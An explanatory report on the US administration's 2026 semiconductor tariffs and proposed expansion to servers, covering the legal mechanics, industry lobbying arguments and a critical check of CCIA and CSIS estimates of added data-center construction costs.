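# Tech industry warnings that expanded 2026 chip tariffs would slow AI data-center construction

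## What did the administration propose in August 2026?

On 27 August 2026, Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering a new tariff on computer chips and goods that contain them, from laptops and game consoles to the servers that fill data centers. Technology trade groups and lobbyists responded that more expensive servers would lead companies to delay or cancel planned data centers, undermining the administration's goal of US leadership in artificial intelligence (AI). A much narrower chip tariff, in force since January, exempted data centers, but the August proposal put that exemption in doubt.

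### Data centers, servers and AI chips

A data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of servers, along with their power supply, cooling and network links. In an AI data center, the servers contain specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Developers need these chips to train AI models and run them for users. Two American companies, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), design the chips involved in the January tariff, but both rely on overseas manufacturers to make them (Avcioglu, 2026, *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs*). Taiwan alone makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback*.

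Chips also account for most data-center spending. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, expects the United States to invest more than $2.7 trillion in data centers by 2030. Its paper *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that about 54 cents of every dollar will go to semiconductors, and that chips make up as much as 87% of the value of a server in an AI facility.

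Hyperscalers and merchant developers build most data centers. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, run very large data centers and pay for them mostly from their own income. Merchant developers build largely with borrowed money, then sell or rent out the capacity. Higher server prices raise costs for both, but merchant developers have to persuade lenders to cover the increase.

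### How importers pay a tariff

A tariff is a tax that a company pays on goods it imports. The company declares the value of the goods to US Customs and Border Protection and identifies them with a code from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of products and their duty rates. Most tariffs are *ad valorem*, a percentage of the declared value. A 25% duty on a $300,000 server is $75,000.

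The foreign seller does not owe the tariff, but it may cut its price to keep the sale. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a tariff that ends up in the buyer's price.

### The January 2026 tariff

Trump imposed the existing chip tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds without a new vote in Congress. The Commerce Department first investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that they do and the president agrees, the president may "adjust" those imports by a tariff or other means.

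In August 2025 Trump announced a 100% tariff on chips and said that some technology companies would be exempt, Fortune (2025) reported. In December he announced tariffs on Chinese chips under a different law but delayed them until June 2027, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump imposes 25pc tariff on imports of AI chips*. That law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows tariffs after an investigation into unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden US commerce. The administration used it again in a November 2026 proposal, which spared servers and chips from outside China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

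Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Trump the results of the Section 232 investigation on 22 December 2025. He found that the United States consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, and the tariff took effect the next day. The Federal Register published the full text as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

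The rate is 25%, and very few products owe it. An import must first fall under one of three codes in the tariff schedule, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover data-processing units and their parts. It must then be, or contain, a logic chip whose performance lies inside one of two bands. The measure of performance is *total processing performance*:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations, then multiplies the result by the numbers' length in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.

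The first band runs from 14,000 to 17,500, and the chip must also have a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second runs from 20,800 to 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), a White House fact sheet from the same day, gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second.

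Both bands have upper limits, so the January tariff does not apply to a chip that scores above 21,100, whatever the buyer plans to use it for.

Even inside the bands, most American buyers do not pay. Trump exempted seven uses:

- US data centers
- repairs and replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer products outside data centers, such as gaming machines, personal computers and cars
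- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the US public sector

The Secretary can add any other use that he thinks strengthens the US technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of chip-based products.

The data-center exemption applies only to a "U.S. data center," defined as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. A company equipping a smaller site with H200s would have to qualify for another exemption, such as the one for startups, or pay the tariff. Importers must also be able to prove the use they claim. The accounting firm EY (2026) advised clients to set up certification and record-keeping for end uses, and to keep exempt purchases separate from others.

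The tariff exempts many domestic uses, and the law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes it as aimed at goods not intended for use in the United States. It follows a deal over China in which Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the US government took a 25% cut, the same rate as the tariff, according to ABC 17 News. Trump also ruled out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often get when they send goods abroad again, which fits White & Case's description.

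The January tariff cost the data-center industry little. Hsiao, of the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) that importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes the low payments to the data-center exemption. The narrow bands probably explain a good part of them too, since a server whose chips fall outside the bands needs no exemption.

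### The second phase and the 1 July report

Lutnick had recommended a two-step plan, whose steps the press and the industry now call Phase 1 and Phase 2. Phase 1 consisted of the narrow tariff and trade negotiations with chip-producing countries. After the negotiations ended, Phase 2 would bring broader tariffs on semiconductors at a "significant" rate and an offset program with better terms for companies investing in US chip production. Trump did not commit to Phase 2. In the operative part of the Federal Register text, he wrote only that he "may consider" such tariffs on chips, the machines that make them, and derivative products, the trade-law term for finished goods that contain chips.

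Trump gave Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, 90 days to report on the negotiations. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* mentions a report of 14 April, exactly 90 days later, that covered talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Trump also noted that Section 232 lets a president take further action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days. That period ended on 13 July, about six weeks before Politico's article.

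The deadline that most concerned data-center companies was 1 July. By then Lutnick had to update the president on the market for chips used in US data centers, so that Trump could decide whether to modify the tariff. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* reported in late August that the Commerce Department had not published the update, and no public version appears to have followed. Lutnick may well have delivered it on time, because Trump asked only that it be sent to him, not that it be published. The Next Web also slightly overstates the update's role by saying it determines whether the exemption survives, since the president makes that decision. Even if Lutnick delivered the update, companies planning data centers that would take years to build had no public guidance on whether their servers would still be exempt when they arrived.

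### Why a tariff on servers differs from a tariff on chips

Most chips enter the United States already inside other products. The Irish Times' *'The threat of the US kneecapping itself is real'* (2025) described how AI chips go after manufacture to Taiwan or Mexico, where workers mount them on circuit boards with other components, and how the boards then go into servers that the assembler exports to the United States. A tariff on only loose chips would miss nearly all of this trade.

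A tariff on chips alone would also reward companies for assembling servers abroad, which the administration wants to discourage. If chips make up 87% of the value of the $300,000 server, or $261,000, a company that imported the chips and assembled the server in Texas would owe $65,250 under a 25% tariff, while a company that had the same server assembled in Mexico would owe nothing. Extending the tariff to derivative products closes that gap, and any serious attempt to tax foreign chips has to include a similar measure.

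The extension also changes the amount owed. If the duty applies to the full value of the product, as the January duty does, the importer of the finished server pays $75,000, because the tax also covers the circuit boards, power supply, casing and assembly. A government could instead tax only the value of the chips inside, which would bring the bill back to $65,250 but would require importers to document each chip's value.

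The August plan would cover far more chips and far more kinds of product than the January tariff, possibly without the exemptions. News coverage tended to present the plan as a step from taxing chips to taxing products, but the January tariff already taxed some products, on a very small scale. It covers any article under the three codes that contains a chip within the bands, so a server full of H200s owes 25% today unless its buyer can claim an exemption.

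### What Politico reported

Politico reporters Ari Hawkins and Gabby Miller cited eight unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The details here come from other outlets' accounts of their article.

The administration was considering tariffs on products made with chips, such as laptops, game consoles and data-center servers, as well as on the chips themselves. Tom's Hardware also relayed that Commerce officials had indicated in private talks that the January exemptions for data centers, research, startups and consumer devices might not carry over. That is the most important item in the article for the data-center warnings, but also among the more tentative. An official who tells a lobbyist that an exemption may lapse could be describing a plan or bargaining.

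Four of the eight people described the structure that Lutnick favored, a form of investment-linked relief. Each company could import chips duty-free up to a limit based on how much production it had committed to build in the United States. Taiwan had already obtained similar terms from Washington. A Taiwanese company building a US chip plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished. A plant designed for 100,000 wafers a year (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) would therefore earn an allowance of 250,000 wafers at first and 150,000 later. Supporters and critics disagree about whether such relief would work. For data centers, it would also need a rule connecting the chipmaker, which earns the allowance, to the server's importer, which owes the duty.

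Avcioglu reported that officials were also weighing a phase-in period and separate tariff rates and import quotas for individual countries. They had not settled the rate, and the whole framework could still change substantially in the following weeks or months. Companies and trade groups had to assume a rate, a list of products and a set of exemptions when they estimated what the tariff would cost, because none of these was fixed in August.

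The White House neither confirmed nor flatly denied the story. Spokesperson Kush Desai told Politico that bringing semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States was a top priority for Trump. An unnamed White House official told Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report, that any reporting about tariffs before an official announcement "should be regarded as baseless speculation". *US weighs a new round of tariffs on semiconductors, Politico reports*, a Business Times article that carried the Reuters text, added that Greer had said in May that no new chip tariffs were imminent, though he thought duties were important for moving production to the United States.

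On 2 September, within a week of the speculation, Lutnick said publicly that the administration was working on a "targeted" and "thoughtful" tariff policy for semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He said that companies that produced in the United States would not pay tariffs, but that those that did not build there should expect them.

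## Who objected, and what did they say would happen?

Jonathan McHale seems to have been the only industry critic named in press accounts of Politico's article. He leads digital policy at the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Free Press Journal reported that McHale compared the data-center buildout to the construction of the transcontinental railroad and warned that added costs and less predictability make such investments harder to justify.

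McHale's point about predictability holds at any tariff rate, because some lenders and boards will withhold money until they know whether a site's servers will be exempt.

The harshest remarks came from people who would not give their names. An official at a major industry group called the plan "kneecapping yourself at the starting line", according to Mint. A tech lobbyist and former Trump official told Politico that it "may be the single dumbest way imaginable to pursue American dominance in AI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *President Trump's Love of Tariffs Comes Into Conflict*.

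These two critics may well be the same person. *Dazi sui chip, l'industria tech USA teme il freno all'AI*, an Italian article published by TecnoAndroid the following day, attributes both remarks to one executive at a large trade association who had worked in the first Trump administration, which fits both English descriptions. TecnoAndroid is not very reliable on details (it says a May 2026 letter was addressed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who only received a copy), so the question remains open, but it would be unsafe to count them as two people.

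Another industry representative complained about Lutnick's plan to let each company import a limited volume of chips duty-free. The representative said the volume under discussion would not be enough even for the hyperscalers, and that they could not buy the chips in the United States because the factories did not exist yet. TecnoAndroid's account includes no figures from the representative, and the administration had not published a formula for checking the complaint.

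### Dearer equipment and scarcer chips

Critics said a tariff could delay construction because it would raise the price of imported chips and servers and make the most advanced chips harder to get.

The argument about price depends on how long it takes to build a chip factory. A tariff usually encourages buyers to switch to domestic suppliers, who do not owe it. But if American factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips, most buyers have to keep importing them and pay the tax. The industry therefore talks as much about timing as about the rate. In June, CCIA called for sparing data centers from "premature" tariffs while US chip production grows.

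The argument about access is that a US tariff could send scarce chips to buyers in other countries, even though it does not reduce the number that factories in Taiwan or South Korea produce. During a shortage, chipmakers can choose their customers, and a tariff lowers what American companies can offer them. If an American company can spend $40,000 on an AI chip, including duty, a 25% tariff leaves $32,000 for the seller after $8,000 in duty. A buyer with the same budget in a country without the tariff can offer the full $40,000. American companies buy so many AI chips that sellers probably could not find enough other customers to replace them, which limits this effect.

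The country quotas that officials were weighing would restrict access much more directly. The Free Press Journal reported that they might also vary with the size of each country's leading chipmakers. Under a strict quota, imports stop at the limit, whatever a buyer is willing to pay. Lutnick's allowance is milder, since a company that used it up could still import chips by paying the duty. The administration had not chosen either, so nobody could tell in August how serious the access problem would be.

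The critics argued that higher costs or late deliveries would make some planned data centers unprofitable, leading developers to delay, shrink or cancel them. The United States would then have less computing capacity for training and running AI models than it would have had without the tariff, and companies in countries without the tariff would gain ground. CCIA had estimated in June that a tariff would delay or cancel about a fifth of the data-center projects planned through 2030.

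The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had made much the same case that month. Its *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) argued that a broad tariff would either curtail data-center construction or drastically raise its cost. ITIF also argued that because AI has military uses, a tariff that slowed American AI would weaken national security, which Section 232, the tariff's legal basis, exists to protect.

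The criticism continued after Lutnick confirmed on 2 September that a chip tariff was being prepared. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that critics told Bloomberg that extending duties to servers could make US data centers more expensive to build. The article does not identify the critics.

### What the lobbyists asked for

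Technology companies and their lobbyists had been making the same case in private. They met with Lutnick and with Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that conducts Section 232 investigations. TecnoAndroid reported that the meetings had become more frequent since early summer but that the mood had worsened, because Lutnick was convinced that tariffs had to apply broadly to bring the supply chain back to the United States.

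They mainly asked that any new duties resemble the January tariff, with its exemptions for data centers and other domestic uses, Mint reported. This request is narrower than their public statements suggest. A tariff on laptops, consoles and loose chips that exempted data centers would meet it, at least for the hyperscalers' largest purchases.

On 21 May, 19 trade associations, including CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the National Retail Federation and several car industry groups, wrote to Lutnick and Greer. In the letter, CTA's *Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026), they asked the administration not to impose any tariffs on chips or products containing them. They wrote mostly about consumer devices but also warned that duties on servers and server racks would raise the cost of AI infrastructure and threaten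 the administration's AI Action Plan.

If the administration went ahead anyway, they wanted it to exempt products with very little chip content, avoid charging several tariffs on the same goods, and consider refunds for products that support exports or US infrastructure. They also wanted any offset program to give credit to large American "off-takers", the companies that commit to buying a factory's output. This could matter a good deal for data centers, because Lutnick's structure gives the allowance to the company that builds a chip plant, while credit for off-takers would let a company such as Amazon earn relief by agreeing to buy the plant's chips.

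The associations also objected to the paperwork. An importer declares a finished server and usually does not know the value and origin of every chip inside it. Suppliers several steps up the supply chain have that information, but they may consider it confidential and sometimes change components during production. The associations therefore wanted any tariff to apply to clearly listed products and to rely only on information that importers already have. This is a serious objection to taxing only the value of the chips in a server, but it is also in tension with the associations' own request for an exemption based on chip content, because an importer would need some of the same information to show that a product qualified.

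By October CCIA wanted a wider exemption than the one it had been defending. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, urged the administration to keep the exemption in all future Section 232 action on chips, stop limiting it to sites above 100 megawatts, and apply it to the coming Section 301 tariffs. Those tariffs were to target foreign excess capacity, but Wagener argued that AI equipment was in shortage, so there was no surplus to correct.

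Wagener also addressed the growing US trade deficit with Mexico, which some people blame on server imports. He found that the number of data-processing units arriving from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. He concluded that a tariff would raise a price that was already rising and would not fix any surge in quantity. But the comparison is not quite like for like. A 2025 AI server contains far more expensive chips than an ordinary 2019 server, so part of the increase comes from importers buying a different product.

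### What was new since the August 2025 letter

CCIA had already made the argument to Trump on 5 August 2025, in a joint letter with TechNet, a network of technology chief executives and senior executives whose companies employ five million Americans. The two groups began by thanking him for his leadership on AI and expressing strong support for moving chip manufacturing back to the United States (TechNet, 2025).

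The two groups argued that a tariff would come too early. They wrote that a new chip factory typically takes at least three to five years after groundbreaking to be ready for production, and that meaningful increases in US capacity would take at least five to seven. In the meantime, they said, tariffs would make AI infrastructure more expensive, put American companies at a disadvantage and probably reduce their market share.

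Most of the lobbyists' August 2026 argument already appears there, and the concern about data centers is even older. In a formal comment to the Commerce Department in May 2025, TechNet warned that tariffs would make data centers harder to build and could add 5% to 25% to the cost of semiconductors, according to O'Bagy, who summarized the comment for the group.

In their joint letter, CCIA and TechNet warned of higher costs and lost market share but did not predict that companies would delay or cancel projects. By August 2026, critics were openly making that prediction, and CCIA had attached an estimate to it. In August 2025, Trump had not yet imposed a Section 232 tariff on chips, so the two groups could only ask him to avoid "overly broad" tariffs. A year later, they also had an exemption to defend, which companies had relied on in their plans.

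A worldwide shortage of memory chips had also developed in the meantime. It made the argument about access stronger than it had been in 2025, when CCIA and TechNet based their case on the lack of American factories.

The industry's position on investment-linked relief had changed less than its complaints about Lutnick's plan imply. In 2025 TechNet and CCIA had themselves suggested that Trump negotiate with the main supplier countries and offer preferential treatment, including a pause on tariffs, in return for investment in US manufacturing. Lutnick's plan involves a similar exchange, but he wanted to set a volume for each company and charge duty above it, while the two groups had proposed terms for whole countries and mentioned no cap. The representative who said the volumes were too small was therefore disputing the size of the allowance, which the two sides could negotiate.

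### What each group had at stake

CCIA has the most direct interest in the data-center exemption. Its members Amazon, Google and Meta buy many servers, so a server tariff would raise their costs immediately. Their stated support for domestic chipmaking is believable, because more chip factories in the United States would give them more suppliers. They also give up little by supporting it, since they are asking the government to encourage those factories by means other than a tax on their own purchases.

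The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has a more mixed membership of 80 companies, including makers of chip tools, data-center operators and consumer electronics firms. A tariff with relief for US production would affect them very differently. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, took a correspondingly moderate position before a House subcommittee in April 2026, saying that trade actions on chips should be "narrowly targeted" and that many obstacles to faster growth in US chip production were domestic (Oxman, 2026). He asked Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories, which was open only to projects that began construction by the end of 2026.

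SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, including those that build and equip the factories. A tariff on imported chips could bring customers to members that manufacture in the United States, but a tariff on imported chipmaking machines would hurt those same members. The January proclamation left open the possibility of both. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, come only from the Dutch company ASML and can cost nearly $400 million each, so a 25% duty could add almost $100 million to the price. SEMI (2026) welcomed the narrow January tariff as a "targeted approach" and urged the administration to consult the industry before going further.

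CTA is mainly concerned about devices. Its members sell laptops, phones and other electronics whose prices had already risen because of the memory shortage, and an exemption limited to data centers would not help them. The administration might therefore be able to divide the coalition by exempting servers but not other electronics.

The memory shortage had already exposed a conflict between data-center companies and other chip buyers. On 3 June 2026 a group of associations wrote to Bessent and Lutnick about an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market (NCTA, *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026). TIA's summary of the letter, *Industry Coalition Letter on Memory Shortage*, attributes the problem to surging demand from AI data centers. SEMI opposed government intervention, warning that it would make the shortage worse (Constantin, *Chip industry warns US against memory market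 meddling*, 2026). A slower buildout would have an obvious advantage for manufacturers that compete with data centers for memory, although few of them would want to pay a chip tariff to get it.

ITI and the Data Center Coalition, which represents companies that own and operate data centers, appear to have made no public statement about the plan in August or September. ITI probably did not approve of the plan, given Oxman's testimony. The coalition's silence is more surprising, given how much its members would have to pay.

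Press accounts of the August plan did not name any company as an opponent either. Companies had objected more openly in 2025. Fortune's *Trump's chip tariff threat sparks pushback from auto industry to tech* (2025) lists Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the objectors. Intel warned that other countries might respond by shutting out American products, and asked the administration to exempt US-made wafers and chips made abroad with American technology.

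The difference may be largely procedural. In 2025 the Commerce Department was running an investigation and inviting written comments, while in August 2026 it had not published a proposal to comment on. Lutnick's plan may also have mattered, because if the department was going to set each company's duty-free allowance according to its investment commitments, a chipmaker or hyperscaler had more to gain from meeting Lutnick privately than from criticising him in the press.

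## How much would a server tariff add to the cost of a data center?

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by Trevor Wagener, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and chip-based products would act as a 15.6% tax on data-center construction. The estimate assumes that the data-center exemption ends and that servers owe the same duty as chips imported on their own. CCIA then used the 15.6% figure to estimate how many projects developers would cancel, delay or move abroad.

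The effective tax on construction is the tariff owed on a data center's imported equipment, as a share of the whole cost of building it. Wagener multiplied three numbers:

computing equipment's share of spending × imported share of that equipment × tariff rate

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

The developer of a $10 billion data center would spend $7.8 billion on servers, networking and storage. Imports would make up $6.24 billion of that, and a 25% duty on them would add $1.56 billion. The calculation includes no duty on the remaining $2.2 billion for the building, power, cooling and other expenses.

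The tariff rate, still undecided in August, is the least certain of the three numbers. The added cost is proportional to the rate. A 10% tariff would add 6.2% to construction costs, and the 100% tariff that Trump announced in 2025 would add 62.4%.

### The share spent on computing equipment

Wagener took the 78% from the market research firm IoT Analytics, which broke down the $290 billion that companies spent on data-center equipment and infrastructure in 2024. Servers accounted for 61%, networking for 10% and storage for 6.5%. Electrical, cooling and other facility systems accounted for 12%, and the firm put the rest under "other". These figures are worldwide and combine AI data centers with ordinary ones.

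Two other estimates are lower. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculated the cost of a US data center built around Nvidia's NVL72, a server rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual type of AI chip. The rack costs about $3 million, or 67% of the $4.5 million total, which also covers land, the building, electrical systems, cooling and other items. CSIS used estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey that put servers at 52% of capital spending, storage at 12% and networking at 1.5%, for a total of 65.5%.

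With those shares, Wagener's formula gives 13.4% and 13.1%. The Bank of Italy figure suits the question better than the 78% because it describes an American AI facility and counts the land and the building. It is still rough, because Carpinelli et al. averaged estimates from several sources and adjusted them for liquid-cooled equipment. They also left out dedicated power plants, so a developer that builds its own would have a lower effective tax.

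### The share that comes from abroad

Wagener's 80% is the midpoint of a range of 70% to 90%. At 70% the effective tax falls to 13.7%, and at 90% it rises to 17.6%, so the $10 billion data center would cost between $1.37 billion and $1.76 billion more.

He credits the 70% to 90% range to the World Trade Organization, but the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) takes it from two other works, a 2015 Federal Reserve note by Byrne and Pinto and the Bank of Italy paper. The note predates the AI buildout by years. In the Bank of Italy paper, Carpinelli and colleagues do not state that range. They found that imports of computers, peripherals and parts came to more than half of US investment in information-processing equipment.

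The 80% figure therefore has a weak source, but it is probably not too high. Wagener also writes, citing Census Bureau figures, that the United States imports more than 95% of its servers. If the same share of all computing equipment were imported, the effective tax would be 18.5%. A company that assembled its servers in the United States would still owe duty on the foreign chips inside them.

Individual projects can also differ from the average. A developer that imports every NVL72 rack would owe $750,000 on each $3 million rack, or 16.7% of the $4.5 million total. But the duty applies to the value declared at the border, which may be less than the data center pays. If an American server brand imports a machine from its contract manufacturer and then adds a markup, it owes no duty on the markup.

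### Pass-through and double taxation

Wagener assumed that pass-through would approach 100%, because a few suppliers dominate the market and buyers have no domestic alternative.

Research on earlier tariffs mostly supports him. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that Americans bore about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, according to Wealth Professional's *Americans are footing 90% of the tariff bill, Fed study reveals*. For the 2018–2019 tariffs, they had estimated that share at virtually 100%. With a pass-through of 90%, the effective tax would be 14%.

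Those are averages across many goods, and AI chips are unusual. Nvidia had a gross margin of 75% in its 2025 financial year, so it could afford to cut prices and absorb part of a tariff. But it has little reason to do so during a shortage, so Wagener's assumption is plausible while the shortage lasts.

He also assumed that no chip would owe duty twice. A company could pay twice if it imported chips into the United States, sent them to Mexico for assembly and brought them back inside a server. On a $300,000 AI server, it would pay $65,250 in duty on the chips and then $75,000 on the finished machine, a total of $140,250, or almost 47% of the server's value. It could not recover the first payment if Trump again ruled out drawback (the refund of duty on goods that are later exported), as he did in January.

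Michael Waugh, an adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, believes that some AI-related trade with Mexico moves through supply chains that cross the border several times (Horwich 2026, *Much more than microchips*).

Many servers take a simpler route, from Taiwan to Mexico and then to the United States. S&P Global (2026) reported that Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling for the manufacturer Pegatron, describes the process. Workers in Mexico put 18 Taiwanese compute trays, which hold the processors, into a rack, add power, cooling and networking equipment, and test the finished machine before it is shipped to the United States. The machine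 enters the country once, so the duty would apply once. Wagener's assumption therefore seems reasonable for complete AI servers but less safe for boards and components.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of his calculation as it was.

| Assumption | Effective tax | Added cost of a $10 billion data center |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's central estimate | 15.6% | $1.56 billion |
| 70% of equipment imported | 13.7% | $1.37 billion |
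| 90% of equipment imported | 17.6% | $1.76 billion |
| 67% of spending on computing equipment | 13.4% | $1.34 billion |
| 65.5% of spending on computing equipment | 13.1% | $1.31 billion |
| 90% pass-through | 14.0% | $1.40 billion |
| 10% tariff | 6.2% | $0.62 billion |

Combining the lowest computing share, the lowest import share and a 90% pass-through gives a cost increase of 10.3%. For a 25% tariff with no exemptions, a range of about 10% to 18% is therefore easier to defend than a single figure of 15.6%.

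These figures cover only the first set of equipment. AI servers can become obsolete within a few years, and the tariff would also apply to their replacements if it were still in force.

### A check against import data

Wagener also estimated the cost for the whole industry. He started with McKinsey's forecast of $2.7 trillion in US data-center spending from 2025 to 2030 and removed one-sixth to exclude 2025, leaving $2.25 trillion. A 15.6% tax on that comes to $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year.

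Customs data provide a check that does not depend on a spending forecast. Hsiao counted $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a 25% duty would come to about $72 billion a year.

The two totals are very close partly by luck, because they cover different goods. In the Pegatron ruling, US customs officials place the NVL72 rack under code 8471.50.0150, the same code that U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a gaming desktop from China* (2018) gave an Asus desktop computer. Hsiao's total therefore probably includes home computers, along with servers that banks, hospitals and universities keep in their own buildings. It leaves out separate storage and networking equipment, which Wagener counted.

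The countries of origin suggest that most of the total is servers. Analysts at the Mexican bank Banamex put US server imports in the first half of 2026 at $72.2 billion from Taiwan and $60.4 billion from Mexico, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Together that is about 93% of Hsiao's total. But the article's percentage shares for the two countries do not match these dollar amounts. Banamex may also have identified servers by the same customs code, in which case its figures would include some desktops.

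Imports were also growing fast. In 2025, the United States imported $86 billion of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico, according to CSIS. Imports of all computers, including peripherals, rose 79% that year to $251 billion, according to Opportimes (2026). In the first half of 2026, imports of processing units alone ran at an annual rate of $286 billion.

Wagener's $70 billion is an annual average for 2026 to 2030, which he calculated by spreading McKinsey's forecast evenly over those years. If imports keep growing, the duty would be much larger in the later years. But a tariff that began late in 2026 would not apply for most of that year, and companies would import less once they had to pay it. About $70 billion is a good estimate of the annual duty at 2026 import levels.

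### The CSIS scenarios

In May 2026 CSIS published a separate estimate that started from the value of the chips. Its researchers calculated that chips in servers make up at least 45% of data-center spending and chips in storage another 9%, which gives the 54 cents in every dollar. They then modelled four versions of the tariff, at rates of 25%, 50% and 100%:

- A tariff on all chips and all products containing them would add $1.44 trillion to the $2.7 trillion buildout at the 100% rate.
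- A tariff on products alone, with loose chips exempt, would cost only about 20% less, because roughly 80% of the chips that the United States imports arrive inside other goods.
- A tariff that exempted Taiwan would add $379.2 billion at the 100% rate.
- A tariff that exempted companies with factories in the United States, or firm plans to build them, would add very little.

CSIS discloses that CCIA's support made the brief possible, so the brief does not independently confirm CCIA's estimate. Both organisations also relied on McKinsey's $2.7 trillion figure. However, CSIS recommended less than CCIA asked for, proposing a five-year exemption for data centers, with tariffs phased in as US chip production grows.

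Some of the researchers' sums are wrong. For the broadest tariff, they wrote that 60% of data-center chips would become more expensive, because the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses. Taxing 60% of the chips at 100% would add roughly $870 billion. But the researchers' figure is $1.44 trillion, which is about 53% of $2.7 trillion and almost the entire value of the chips.

The larger figure may still be more accurate. The 60% import share is an average for all chips, including those in cars and appliances, and the United States imports a much higher share of its AI chips. At a 25% rate, the CSIS method gives an effective tax of 8.1% if developers import 60% of their chips and 13.5% if they import all of them. Both are below Wagener's 15.6%, partly because he counted the whole server and CSIS counted only the chips.

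The Taiwan scenario has a similar problem. CSIS subtracted Taiwan's 44.2% share of US logic chips from the 60% and concluded that the tariff would apply to 15.8% of data-center chips. It then raised chip costs by 31.6%, twice that share, and used a chip total of $1.2 trillion instead of $1.44 trillion. Applying 15.8% to $1.44 trillion gives an increase of about $228 billion, well below the published $379.2 billion.

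Even $228 billion could be too high, because CSIS warned that 44.2% might understate Taiwan's share of data-center chips. Customs officials also ruled that Pegatron's racks remained Taiwanese for trade-remedy purposes after assembly in Mexico, because the compute trays gave them their essential character. If the administration applied the same test, an exemption for Taiwan could cover many servers that arrive from Mexico, making the figure too high for a second reason.

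The brief also dates the January 2026 proclamation to January 2025, a slip that does not affect the calculations.

CSIS does not expect a 100% tariff on everything, so the $1.44 trillion is best read as an extreme case. Of the four scenarios, the exemption for investing companies is closest to the plan Lutnick favored in August. His cap on each company's duty-free imports would put the cost between almost nothing and the full duty. If allowances covered half the value of a data center's imported equipment, Wagener's 15.6% estimate would fall to 7.8%, or $780 million on a $10 billion project. The size of the allowances could change the cost more than any of the disputed percentages in Wagener's formula.

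Wagener also calculated the effective tax if the administration exempted servers but kept a 25% duty on other chips and chip-based products. He put it at 4.7%, or 1.9% if the duty were also cut to 10%.

### What metal tariffs already add

Some data-center equipment is already subject to tariffs. Horwich reported that Waugh calculated AI-related imports at $379 billion in 2025, using a broad definition that included copper and cooling equipment. By Waugh's calculation, these imports faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other imports, largely because exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-related goods.

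Developers also pay Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper. Trump restructured these in April 2026 through a proclamation, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff is 50% of full value for goods made almost entirely of the metals and 25% for goods made substantially of them, according to the National Law Review. The rate for certain industrial and electrical-grid equipment is 15% until 1 January 2028, when it rises to 25%, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*.

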